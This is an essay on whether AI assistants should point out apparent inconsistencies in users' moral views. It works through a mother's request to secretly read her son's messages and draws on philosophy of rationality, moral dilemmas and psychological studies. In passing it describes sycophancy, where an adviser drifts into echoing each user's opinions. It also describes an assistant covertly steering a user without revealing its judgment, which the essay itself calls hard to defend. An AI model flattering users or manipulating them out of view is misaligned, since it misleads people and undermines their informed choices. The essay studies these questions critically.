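# Should AI assistants point out inconsistencies in users' moral views?

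## The question and the three things an assistant can do

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer in ordinary language. People bring them personal and moral questions as well as coding and homework, and anyone who uses one often enough will eventually write things that are inconsistent. For example, a user might state a general view about honesty or loyalty and later ask for help with something that seems to go against it. An assistant that notices could mention the inconsistency or let it pass, as a friend might, and it is far from obvious what it should do.

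The rest of this report uses one example, the phone example. A user tells an assistant that reading another person's private messages without consent is always wrong. Later she asks it to help her secretly read her sixteen-year-old son's messages. She does not mention her earlier statement and may well have forgotten it.

Her plan seems to break her own rule, since "always" allows no exceptions. Most people would still want to hear more before calling her inconsistent, because parents have responsibilities for a sixteen-year-old that they do not have for a neighbour. Her son takes no part in the conversation, and his privacy matters whatever she believes. An assistant might refuse to help with secret reading for his sake alone, even if she had never mentioned privacy. The narrower question here is what the assistant should do about the apparent conflict between what she said and what she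 now wants.

The assistant could *surface* the conflict, which means telling or showing a user that two of their moral views, or a view and an act, appear to conflict. For example, it could reply, "You wrote earlier that reading someone's private messages without consent is always wrong. Reading your son's messages in secret looks like a case of that."

*Silence* means noticing the apparent conflict and continuing with the task without mentioning it. The assistant might reply, "Sure. What you can see depends on the phone, so let's start with which model he has." An assistant that never connected her two messages is not silent in this sense, although the user can't tell the difference.

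*Deference* means leaving someone else, usually the user, to resolve the conflict. For example, the assistant might say, "You know him and I don't, so whether to do this is your decision." It could also defer to the boy's other parent, or to a counsellor it suggests she talk to.

An assistant can defer to her by leaving the decision with her, whether or not it points out the conflict. Deferring silently gives her less than it seems to, because she decides without the one observation that might have changed her mind. An assistant can also decline to defer. It might point out the conflict and then tell her she should leave the phone alone, or it might keep quiet about the conflict and steer her towards an open talk with her son without explaining why. This quiet steering seems the hardest to defend, since she cannot argue with a judgment she never sees.

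### What is in conflict, and how she might react

Her statement about private messages is a *moral principle*, a general claim about which kinds of act are right or wrong. A *case judgment* is a verdict on one act or situation, for instance that it would be all right to read her son's messages this week. She has not stated that case judgment, so the assistant has to infer it from her request, and it could infer wrongly. She might think the plan is wrong but be so frightened for her son that she doesn't care. She has something to rethink if she holds two judgments that clash, but if she is about to act against a judgment she still holds, she may only need help doing what she already believes is right.

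*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people may feel when they notice that their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. The psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the term in the 1950s. The discomfort gives her a motive to respond to the conflict but doesn't determine how. Either dropping the plan or changing the subject would relieve it.

How a person resolves an inconsistency often depends on *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion she wants to reach. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore et al., 2022) treats it as part of a wider tendency to accept information that fits one's worldview and attack information that doesn't, and cites evidence that more education does not reduce this tendency. A worried mother who badly wants to see the messages will probably find it easier to think of arguments for looking than against.

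Suppose the assistant points out the conflict. She might decide that "always" was too strong, and that a parent may look only when she has serious grounds to fear for a child's safety. A month later, with no such grounds, she leaves her daughter's diary shut. This would be *genuine revision*, meaning a change of view that rests on reasons, lasts, and carries over to new cases. Keeping the principle and giving up the plan could also result from genuine revision.

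*Rationalization* can sound much the same at first. She answers that she is entitled to read the messages because she pays for the phone. If she would never accept that argument from an employer who pays for her own phone, it did not lead her to her plan, and she is using it only to defend the plan. One reply will rarely show which of these has happened. "He's a minor and I'm responsible for him" could be a carefully considered basis for a better principle, or the first respectable reason she thought of.

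She might also write "that was about something else" and go back to asking about the settings. This is *dissociation*, in which she keeps her commitments about both privacy and parenting by not thinking about them together. Some people get angry, and in *backlash* they hold the challenged view more strongly or turn against whoever raised the conflict. She might become surer that parents are entitled to read everything, or close the chat and look for a program that won't bring up the conflict.

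Much of the case for or against speaking up depends on how often people react in each of these ways, which is an empirical question.

### Where the question came from

Philosophers worked on a version of this question before chatbots came into wide use. *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) proposed an AI that would monitor the physical and environmental factors affecting a person's moral decisions, alert them to their biases, and advise them on the right course of action according to their own values. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea in more detail. An *artificial moral adviser* is a proposed AI system meant to help people make moral decisions.

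Giubilini and Savulescu begin by observing that people fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment puts a paper cup in the wrong bin because she has no time to find out where it goes. Racist intuitions distort the judgments of people who sincerely believe in equality. People who oppose violence in principle become aggressive when their blood sugar is low. Giubilini and Savulescu propose a software adviser that would take the user's moral criteria directly or work out a set of rules from the user's answers to its questions. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank the available options by how well they comply with them. Its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." A pool of moral experts would set limits so that the adviser never recommended killing or stealing.

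Such an adviser would sometimes give advice that its user found unacceptable, and Giubilini and Savulescu see this as an advantage. In their example, a person who wants to do the most good impartially, as utilitarianism requires, learns that this would mean giving most of their income to charity. The person might come to accept a stricter duty to give, settle for giving a third of their income instead of half, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that such adjustments lead to reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and considered judgments cohere. In the phone example, an adviser applying the mother's stated principle would tell her not to read the messages, and she would have to give up either the plan or the principle.

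Much of the proposal's appeal comes from cases like the cup, where the person lacks only a fact. Hardly anyone would mind learning which bin to use. The mother's difficulty is that her commitment to other people's privacy conflicts with her commitment to looking after her son. A program that takes only the first commitment as its input will favor privacy from the start.

Later writers made the part about inconsistency explicit. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, describe advisers that could point out inconsistencies in users' reasoning and correct people who are about to act against their declared values. They worry about users who adopt such advice without understanding it, and they prefer Socratic designs, which question users instead of telling them what to do. They use "deference" to mean a user relying on the machine's authority, whereas in this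 report it means the assistant deferring to the user.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues raised an objection from psychology. They argued that the proposal assumes a user has one stable set of values, which people do not have. People's judgments of the same harm change with the framing, such as whether someone caused it by acting or by failing to act, and whether there was physical contact. On this account, people construct their moral preferences as they need them, given their surroundings and the options in front of them, so a user could never enter their "true" values free of bias. Liu and colleagues think people need this variation to respond to new situations, and do not regard it as a defect to repair.

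The mother may have written her sentence about private messages while thinking of a jealous husband or a prying employer, and an assistant that treats it as a general rule that covers her son may be attributing to her a view she never held. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a later proposal for personalised advisers, adds that people often do not explicitly hold or recognise their own values. She may always have believed in an exception for parents but never had reason to say so.

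Liu and colleagues also disagree with Giubilini and Savulescu's prediction that surprising advice would "force us to reflect". They argue that advice gives users no motive to follow it, and that users judge it with the same biases it was supposed to correct. They expect people to follow the suggestions they like and reject the others, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". A system that learned from what its users accepted and rejected could gradually come to repeat each user's own opinions. This is close to what AI researchers now call *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

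The prediction about reactions was an extrapolation, mostly from research into how people take in scientific and political claims. It also drew on one set of studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict depended on whether it matched their existing political and moral intuitions. The two objections to surfacing are also in some tension. If shifting priorities are a healthy part of moral thinking, then a mother who dismisses a reminder of her earlier principle may be thinking well, and it is hard to attribute her refusal to bias. The point about unstable values seems stronger, and it applies to a chatbot as much as to the adviser of 2017. A sentence the user wrote last month is weak evidence of what she believes today, which is a reason to describe the conflict as apparent when raising it.

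### From moral advisers to chatbots

The software that reached the public was the general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in 2026 that it had passed one billion active users (CTV News). About half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026).

A fair number of these people want advice about their lives. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a US poll from April, 25% of respondents had used AI to get advice on a personal matter, while half said they would not consider it. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users in the US use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. That group includes people who chat with an AI for amusement, but 53% of it agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven adult internet users.

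The habit also seems to be growing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) classified 68,000 prompts from public datasets and found that people increasingly treated chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026, younger users more than older ones. The uses they tracked include leaving it to the chatbot to judge what is right or what someone ought to do. They also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who were often unaware of how much they did this and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis.

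The move from artificial moral adviser to chatbot changes the question as well as the number of people it affects. Someone who set up an adviser would have asked for moral correction and entered the standards to apply. The mother in the phone example asked only for help with a phone, so if the assistant points out a conflict in her moral views, it offers something she did not request, based on a remark she may have made for another purpose.

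Nobody has good figures on how often this situation arises. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April of that year and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those, which leaves at most a quarter for parenting, ethics and everything else. The conversations about relationships and careers must also include many moral questions. However, Anthropic might not have counted the mother's request, because it looked for people asking what they should do, and she has already decided.

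*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) comes closer to measuring conflict. It drew on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Only 92 of them asked for advice, and 23 of those 92 involved a tension between values. A tension is weaker than an inconsistency, since a person can care about both honesty and kindness without contradicting themselves. The count also covers only the first message of each conversation, so it can't include cases where a user states a principle in one message and goes against it in a later one.

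## What moral inconsistency is and when it is a fault

A *moral inconsistency*, as the term is used here, is a set of moral judgments, principles or acts that nobody can uphold together without drawing a further distinction. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people call someone inconsistent for breaking her own rules, treating two friends differently or changing her mind about abortion. Many apparent inconsistencies disappear once the person draws such a distinction, and sometimes she already had it in mind.

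### Four kinds of conflict and a change of mind

The simplest kind of moral inconsistency is holding two principles that contradict each other. A man might believe that lying is always wrong and also that white lies are fine. A white lie is a lie, so he can't be right about both, and we can see this without knowing anything about his life. He probably expressed the two views on different occasions, the first when a colleague lied to him and the second after he politely told a host that he had enjoyed a dinner party.

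A principle can also conflict with a judgment about a particular case. A woman believes people must always keep their promises, yet she thinks her brother was right to miss a dinner he had promised to attend, because he was driving an injured cyclist to hospital. This conflict depends on the fact that he had promised.

A person's judgments about two cases can conflict even if she hasn't stated a principle. Suppose a manager excuses one employee for arriving late and reprimands another for the same thing. She is inconsistent only if the cases have no *relevant difference*, meaning a feature that justifies judging them differently. For example, the first employee may have had a sick child that morning. To accuse her of inconsistency is to claim that no such feature exists, which is much harder to establish than a contradiction and easy to get wrong.

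A view can conflict with conduct, as when a driver who thinks speeding is wrong speeds to work most mornings. His beliefs may still be consistent, since it can be true both that speeding is wrong and that he speeds. The conflict with his behaviour need not be a failure of reasoning. The philosopher John Broome argues in *Rationality versus normativity* (2021) that rationality is a property of a person's mind. His example is someone who means to return a borrowed book and posts it, but the post loses it and she never finds out. Her conduct doesn't match her intention, but there is nothing wrong with her thinking.

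Changing one's mind over time is not inconsistent. Someone who thought at twenty that everyone has a duty to serve in the army, and at forty that nobody does, never held the two views together. When Broome (2005) states a requirement of rationality in full in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, he ties it to what a person believes and intends at a single time. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, quotes Bernard Williams's remark that beliefs which change too often for internal reasons are really "propositional moods", but a single revision is far from that. However, a chat history puts sentences from different months side by side, so a user who has changed her mind will look the same as one who contradicts herself.

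### The phone example as three claims

The mother's situation comes down to three claims:

- P: Reading another person's private messages without consent is always wrong.
- F: The mother's plan is to read her son's private messages without his consent.
- J: The mother's plan is permissible.

If P and F are true, her plan is a case of something that is always wrong, so it isn't permissible and J is false. The three therefore cannot all be true. Any two can be true together, but they imply that the third is false.

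She could amend P by adding an exception for parents with good reason to worry. She could reject J and conclude that her plan is wrong. She could also question F, though it looks like a plain fact. Her son may have agreed, when he got the phone at twelve, that she could check it whenever she liked, and she would need more moral thinking to decide whether that agreement still counts as consent at sixteen. Or she could make F false by asking him to show her the messages instead.

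Each of these options would make her views consistent, so she can't use logic alone to choose among them. She has to think about what privacy is for, how much danger her son is in, and what a parent owes a sixteen-year-old.

Consistency is also easy to achieve. As Queloz points out, people can nearly always get it by adding qualifications, much as astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition kept adding epicycles, or circles upon circles, to save their model of the heavens. "Always wrong, except when I do it" is consistent with F and J. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) treats the consistency of a theory's principles as only one of three conditions for coherence, and requires a coherent theory to cover its subject systematically and without gaps. The mother doesn't need a theory, but if her new exception for parents is unconnected to her other beliefs about privacy or children, she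 has removed the contradiction without improving her view.

### What a demand for consistency asks of her

Believing P and F does not by itself mean that she must reject J. Jonathan Way's survey of the debate, *The Normativity of Rationality*, explains why. Imagine a man who believes something through wishful thinking, despite conclusive evidence against it. Suppose that if you believe something, rationality requires you not to believe its opposite, and that people should do what rationality requires. Then he should not believe the opposite, even though the evidence supports it. The same kind of rule gives a worse result for intentions. Under it, a candidate who intends to get a job, and believes he can get it only by assassinating his main rival, should intend to assassinate him.

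Broome and others avoid this by moving the brackets. The two readings of the mother's case are:

- Narrow scope: If she believes P and F, rationality requires that [she does not believe J].
- Wide scope: Rationality requires that [if she believes P and F, she does not believe J].

On the narrow reading, if she holds P and F, she is required to give up J. On the wide reading, she is required only to avoid holding all three, so she can give up any one of them. In his 2005 paper, Broome compares the step from the wide reading to the narrow one with a familiar fallacy. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. From this and the fact that Tom is a bachelor, it doesn't follow that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year.

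Having a reason to do one of two things doesn't give you a reason to do each of them. In Broome's example, you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch on the table or by killing yourself. You have a reason to eat the lunch but none to kill yourself. Likewise, even if the mother has a reason to remove the conflict, she may have no reason to do so by giving up her plan.

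Giubilini and Savulescu's software adviser derives its advice from the user's own principles. If a man believes that disloyal relatives deserve to be cut off, and that his sister was disloyal, the adviser would tell him to cut her off. On the wide-scope reading, it could tell him only that those two beliefs don't fit with his plan to invite her for Christmas. Likewise, an assistant that notices the mother's conflict can tell her that her claims don't fit together, but it needs a separate moral argument to add "so you shouldn't read his messages."

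Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder object that the wide-scope reading treats every way out of a conflict as equally good, which Way's survey calls the symmetry problem. Treating them equally seems right for contradictory beliefs, but not for *akrasia*, which means failing to intend what you believe you should do. The driver who thinks he should slow down, but doesn't intend to, could escape the conflict by forming the intention. He could also escape it by ceasing to believe that he should slow down, but that doesn't look like a rational response. Defenders of the wide-scope reading usually accept the difference and explain it by a further principle. Critics answer that this principle either brings the original problem back or explains the difference by itself, leaving the wide-scope reading unnecessary. The dispute is unresolved, but it suggests that the mother has more freedom if her beliefs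 conflict than if she is about to do something she thinks is wrong.

In "Why be Rational?" (2005), Kolodny also asked the more basic question of what reason anyone has to be coherent. One answer is that coherence helps people do other things they ought to do, but in a particular case it may not. The candidate who forms the intention to kill his rival has made his intentions fit together and done nothing worthwhile. Another answer is that nobody would count as having beliefs and intentions without being coherent, but people who contradict themselves or act against their own judgment still have both. Even if a general tendency towards coherence is useful, which Kolodny doubts, that wouldn't explain what is wrong with each lapse. According to Way's survey, Kolodny also finds it "outlandish" to rank "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

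Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood reply that the reasons to be rational may be internal to rationality, just as the reasons to be moral are internal to morality. The comparison is not entirely convincing. It is easy to name a moral reason for not taking a sandwich from the office fridge (it belongs to someone else), but much less clear what the corresponding reason for coherence would be. Broome is undecided about whether rationality gives people reasons. In 2005 he called it an open question and said that his earlier assumption that it does had been careless. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he still could not find a satisfactory argument that it does.

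The mother does not need an answer to this question. P, F and J can't all be true, so if she believes all three, she is mistaken about at least one. If J is false, she is about to wrong her son. If P is false, she may hold back when he needs her help, or condemn other parents unfairly. These possible harms to her son and to other parents give her a reason to look into the conflict, and that reason would be just as strong if consistency had no value in itself.

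### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known case for seeking consistency in ethics treats it as part of a method for improving moral views. People using the method adjust their principles and judgments to each other in the light of argument, aiming for reflective equilibrium, the state that Giubilini and Savulescu hoped their adviser would lead to. John Rawls named this state in 1971, and Norman Daniels developed the method further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

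The method of reflective equilibrium starts from *considered judgments*, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain those judgments and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgment disagree, she may revise either. In the narrow version, she only smooths out irregularities in what she already thinks. In the wide version, which Rawls and Daniels prefer, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on subjects such as human psychology. She may revise any of these, and Rawls allows that she might end up with a radically different sense of justice.

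Neither of the mother's moral claims does well by this standard. She formed J while frightened for her son, and she may have written P without thinking about children at all. She could test P on other cases. Suppose a nurse reads the messages on an unconscious patient's phone to find out whom to call. If the mother thinks the nurse did right, P was too strong even apart from her son's case. That would support an exception better than her wish to read his messages this week does. Daniels similarly argues that the background theories behind a moral principle should rest on something other than the judgments the principle was meant to fit.

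Reflective equilibrium does not require people to begin with consistent views. Some philosophers have suggested excluding logically inconsistent judgments at the outset, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the method's proponents largely reject such limits, because the process itself is supposed to settle which judgments survive. Philosophers also disagree about judgments that a person holds without much confidence. Rawls would set them aside, but the encyclopedia gives the counterexample of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. If he discards the faint judgments first, he loses what might have corrected the others. A person who always settles a conflict in favour of her stronger conviction runs the same risk.

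Nobody can carry out the full method, since it requires considering every principle and every argument. It also doesn't guarantee good views. People can hold terrible views with confidence, and a bigot could make his judgments agree by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. So the case for consistency here is fairly modest. A person who notices a conflict knows which views to re-examine, and doing so sometimes leads to a better view.

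### Conflicts that may need no repair

Even someone with consistent principles can face a moral conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student during the Second World War whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to go and fight, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. He believed both that he ought to go and that he ought to stay.

In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Marcus argued that such dilemmas do not show a person's rules to be inconsistent. On her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. In a world without the war, the student could have met both obligations. Similarly, a criminal defence lawyer must keep her clients' confidences but must also tell the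 court if a client commits perjury. These rules are consistent on Marcus's definition because clients might never commit perjury. As the encyclopedia points out, this does not help a lawyer whose client has just done so.

A dilemma becomes a contradiction only if one adds further principles. Let A be joining the fight and B staying at home. The student ought to do A, he ought to do B, and he can't do both. Two lines of argument turn this into a contradiction:

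1. Suppose that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and that if one act brings about another, an obligation to do the first is also an obligation to do the second. Doing B brings it about that he doesn't do A. Since he ought to do B, he ought not to do A. But he also ought to do A, so A is both obligatory and forbidden.
2. Suppose that people can do whatever they ought to do, and that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Then the student ought to do A and B together, so he can do them together, and by hypothesis he can't.

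Philosophers who deny that real dilemmas exist keep these principles and conclude that one of the student's obligations must give way. Those who accept dilemmas reject at least one of the principles. Bernard Williams, for instance, denied that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. A third option is to redescribe the obligation. If a swimmer can save only one of two drowning people, most of us think she ought to save one or the other and does no wrong whichever she saves.

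By Marcus's definition, many users who seem inconsistent are not. If the mother had written only that she should respect her son's privacy and that she should keep him safe, her principles would have been consistent, even if they were hard to reconcile that week. Her actual claim included the word "always", but she could still say, "This is wrong, and I have to do it." She would then be keeping P and F, rejecting J, and seeing herself as facing a dilemma. An assistant that told her she was contradicting herself would be taking a side in the dispute about dilemmas, probably unintentionally.

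Queloz goes further and doubts that moral truths form a system. Truths about geography have to fit together because they describe one planet. If two of someone's beliefs about where Paris is conflict, at least one is mistaken, and she should lose confidence in both until she finds the error. Queloz draws on *value pluralism*, the view that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles the conflicts. If pluralists are right, someone who finds that honesty conflicts with kindness need not have made a mistake, and she need not lose confidence in either value. She has to judge which matters more in the situation. She may still regret overriding the other value, or have reason to apologise or make amends. The mother might read the messages, find that her son is safe, and still owe him an explanation.

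Queloz thinks AI can help with such decisions by reminding people of considerations they had overlooked. One system he discusses, Kaleido, generates a hundred considerations for a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, then filters them for relevance. But he thinks no system can judge for the person who has to act what matters most to her. Even if an adviser knew her values perfectly and told her which action best fit them, she would still have to ask herself whether to take it.

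Pluralism is controversial. Utilitarians measure everything on one scale, and Kantians hold that real obligations never conflict. Queloz replies that our moral ideas are a historical jumble of traditions, and that anyone who thinks they form a neat system should explain how that came about. This challenge seems fair if moral truths depend on those traditions, but weaker if they don't. Even if pluralism is right, it doesn't make P, F and J consistent. Privacy can count against reading the messages while his safety counts in favour, but the same plan can't be both "always wrong" and "permissible". A pluralist can explain the mother's inconsistency by saying that she turned one value among several into a rule without exceptions.

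A person can also have good reason for each of a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in her new book but, having made mistakes in earlier books, writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. The statements in the book and the claim in the preface cannot all be true. Yet she seems entirely reasonable, and so does a philosopher who expects some of his present views to turn out wrong. Anyone with a little humility about ethics is in this position. Makinson tentatively concluded that each belief is rational but the whole set is not, and called this implication "perhaps unwelcome". In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looked for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them.

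Simple arithmetic shows why the inconsistency is a problem for the mother but not for the author. At most two of P, F and J are true, so the mother's probabilities for them should add up to no more than 2, an average of about 67%. She can't reasonably be sure of all three. If the author's book makes 300 statements, the preface brings the total to 301, of which at most 300 are true, so her probabilities can average as much as 99.7%. She can be nearly certain of every statement, and she can't tell from the inconsistency which one to change. Conflicts deserve attention when they are among a few confident beliefs, but usually not when they are vague and spread across everything a person thinks.

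Computer scientists have begun to debate the same question about AI systems. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' answers into formal logic to look for contradictions. In one example, a model first called equitable distribution a strict obligation, then allowed that the benefits might justify favouring high-traffic branches, although this compromised equal access. The study counts this as a logical inconsistency, and it is one, because the model had called the obligation "strict". But what the prompts implied about the benefits had changed, and a thoughtful person might also have softened her rule after learning more.

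Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, object to treating moral consistency in language models as an unqualified good. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and even desirable. They would keep consistency as a norm but let a model depart from it for recognisable moral or contextual reasons, provided it makes those reasons transparent. They also call recent benchmarks that simply reward consistency misguided and potentially counterproductive.

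Their proposal is about what models should do, but the two conditions are also a sensible test for people. If the mother can say why her son's case is different, and she would accept that reason from another parent, there is little left to object to. One could reply that she is then no longer inconsistent, because she has drawn the further distinction the definition asks for, but I think that is mostly a dispute about wording. Either way, a departure from a stated principle may be a good judgment whose reason nobody has yet spelled out.

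### Acting against one's own view

Observers don't simply think worse of someone for falling short of their own standards, although this inconsistency, commonly called hypocrisy, may seem the clearest moral fault. In *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, Schwartz and Inbar (2023) tested this with three versions of each of sixteen everyday misdeeds, including speeding, gossiping, littering and illegally downloading films. In one version, for example, Sam often speeds although he believes it is wrong. In another, he often speeds and does not believe it is wrong. The control version doesn't mention his beliefs.

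In the first study, 302 US participants each read about six misdeeds and rated both the act and the person. When Sam believed speeding was wrong, participants judged his speeding more wrong but his character better than in the control version. When he saw nothing wrong with it, they judged his character worse and the act about the same as in the control version.

Schwartz and Inbar explain the character ratings by *metadesires*, which are preferences about which of one's conflicting desires should win. Observers seem to assume that a man who speeds against his conscience would prefer to follow it. In a second study, with 391 participants, perceived metadesires statistically accounted for the effect on character ratings. A third study, in which 1,092 participants each read a single scenario, found the same pattern, and the effects depended on how acceptable participants themselves thought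 the behaviour was.

These were brief descriptions of strangers committing minor offences, so the results may not carry over to a mother deceiving her son. Observers' ratings also can't settle whether acting against one's conscience is a fault. But they fit the asymmetry that Kolodny and Schroeder pointed out. Sam could become consistent by driving more slowly or by deciding that speeding is fine, and people would think less of him for the second. If the mother tells an assistant, "I know this is wrong, but I'm going to look," her guilt is a sign that she still cares about her son's privacy. Pressing her to be consistent could lead her to leave the phone alone or to stop feeling guilty.

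## How reliably an inconsistency can be recognised

An assistant can rightly tell the mother in the phone example that she is inconsistent only if four things are true: she meant what she wrote about private messages, she still believes it, her words mean what they seem to mean, and nothing she left unsaid makes her son's case relevantly different from the cases she had in mind. If any of these is false, her views may not conflict, even though her two messages plainly appear to.

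### What a transcript leaves out

People type many moral claims they don't hold. A novelist asks for a sermon in which a priest condemns divorce, then gets help with her own divorce papers. A student practising for a debate argues that eating meat is wrong, and an hour later wants a recipe for lamb. An assistant can usually recognise that such claims may not be the user's own views while the request for a sermon or a debate speech is still in the conversation, but it is much less likely to do so if it sees only the claim.

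One-sided drafting is a harder case, because the writer often believes part of what she writes. Suppose the mother's sentence comes from a complaint to her employer, who had been reading staff messages. "Always wrong" makes a stronger letter than "wrong in an office, without warning", and nobody expects a complaint to list the exceptions. She could sign it honestly without ever having considered whether it applies to children. If the assistant helped with the letter, it may have suggested the word "always".

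In ordinary speech, "always" often means "nearly always", as in "she's always late", so an assistant can misread a user's statement of a moral view. It can just as easily misread a later message that seems to contradict that view. A man who has called gambling immoral and then asks how betting odds work may be trying to understand how his brother gambled away his savings.

The mother may also know something that changes the case. Perhaps the school rang this morning about a grown man who has been writing to her son. She is in a hurry to find the settings and sees no need to explain herself to the assistant. The conversation would look the same if the school hadn't rung, so the assistant can't infer from her silence that there is no relevant difference.

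The assistant can ask her, but her answer will clear up some of these doubts better than others. She knows best whether she meant the sentence and still believes it. But she has no special authority on the moral question of whether a threat from a stranger justifies secret reading, and she might have thought of the difference she names only when asked.

### Old statements in memory

Some assistants store information about a user and draw on it in later conversations. The mother may have written her sentence in March and asked about the phone in October. If she changed her mind in between, the assistant may have no record of it. A stored note is also likely to be shorter than the conversation it came from. "Thinks reading private messages without consent is always wrong" leaves out that she was writing about an employer. If the family shares one account, her son may have written the original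 sentence.

Researchers are already building systems that look for tensions in such records. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects observations of what a person does on a computer. A language model groups observations that contradict each other or form a pattern, infers a motive from each group, and then repeats the process on those inferences. In one example, the program concludes that a user wants to learn but has taken on too many commitments to make time for it.

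Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings of this system's inferences and those of an existing method, on a scale from −3 to 3. The new system scored much higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). They conclude that it gains depth without sacrificing accuracy, and both accuracy scores are well above the midpoint. But they also give an example in which the inference depends heavily on which facts the system considers together. A person juggling administrative tasks looks overcommitted if she has also volunteered for extra work, but like a procrastinator if she also has a pile of urgent tasks unfinished. An assistant could go wrong in the same way if it compared the mother's request with her remark about privacy but left out the complaint to her employer.

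### Judgments that shift on their own

When a person's moral statements conflict over time, sometimes neither reflects a settled view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all from the UK, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, and did so again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed, typically by almost two points, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

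Few of these changes seem to have been made for reasons. Among the 241 participants who answered a third time, those who had switched sides before were more likely to switch again, which one would not expect if they had changed their minds after careful thought. Participants who said they had changed their minds by thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about 19% of the switches. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, people often misreport their own thinking, and some of the changes may be measurement error, such as careless answers to far-fetched questions. However, the ratings were about as stable as those in earlier research on other moral judgments, including questionnaires that ask about general principles. The mother's sentence about private messages is a general principle, so there is no reason to think it is more stable than her judgment about a particular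 case.

A user who gives opposite verdicts a week apart may be wavering, without ever having held both at once. If so, "you seem to be in two minds about this" would describe her better than "you're contradicting yourself".

The same problem arises with pairs of similar cases. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the cases in each pair morally equivalent. The two ratings differed for 62% of the pairs, although even a one-point gap counted. Some participants then judged the cases again, still one at a time, and 38% of their differences disappeared. Others judged them again with both cases on one screen, and 52% disappeared.

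The 38% can't be entirely noise. If people's answers had only varied randomly around a fixed view, new differences would have replaced the old ones, but this group's average inconsistency score fell from 5.11 to 3.68 out of a possible 25. People were apparently correcting some of their judgments without anyone pointing out a problem. An assistant that points out every apparent inconsistency immediately will therefore sometimes raise one that the user would have corrected at the next opportunity.

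### Whether an outsider sees more

An outsider does have an advantage in recognising inconsistency. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments, meaning that the researchers fixed their analyses in advance. The samples, of 814 and 1,623 people, were representative of the UK population. Participants reviewed their own judgments and other people's for consistency. In the first experiment, they recognised inconsistency more often in others' judgments, on both moral and non-moral questions. The second experiment found the same and tested three explanations.

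One explanation was motivated reasoning, since people may prefer not to see their own inconsistencies. Motivated reasoning supposedly weakens when people have to account for their judgments to others, so Luptakova and colleagues varied how accountable participants were, but this made no difference. This result alone doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because accountability may not weaken it much. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports five preregistered studies of how self-interest distorts judgments of moral character, which found no consistent evidence that accountability reduced the distortion.

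Participants may have put more effort into checking other people's judgments, since they spent longer on them, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the difference.

The remaining explanation was limited insight into other people's reasoning. I know why I treated two cases differently, but if I can't see your reasons, your judgments may look inconsistent to me when they aren't. This explanation matters most for an assistant, because it would mean that some of the extra inconsistencies an outsider finds are false alarms. Luptakova and colleagues used low confidence as a sign of limited insight and found no support for the idea. But confidence is an indirect measure, because someone who doesn't know that the school rang could be quite sure that the mother is inconsistent.

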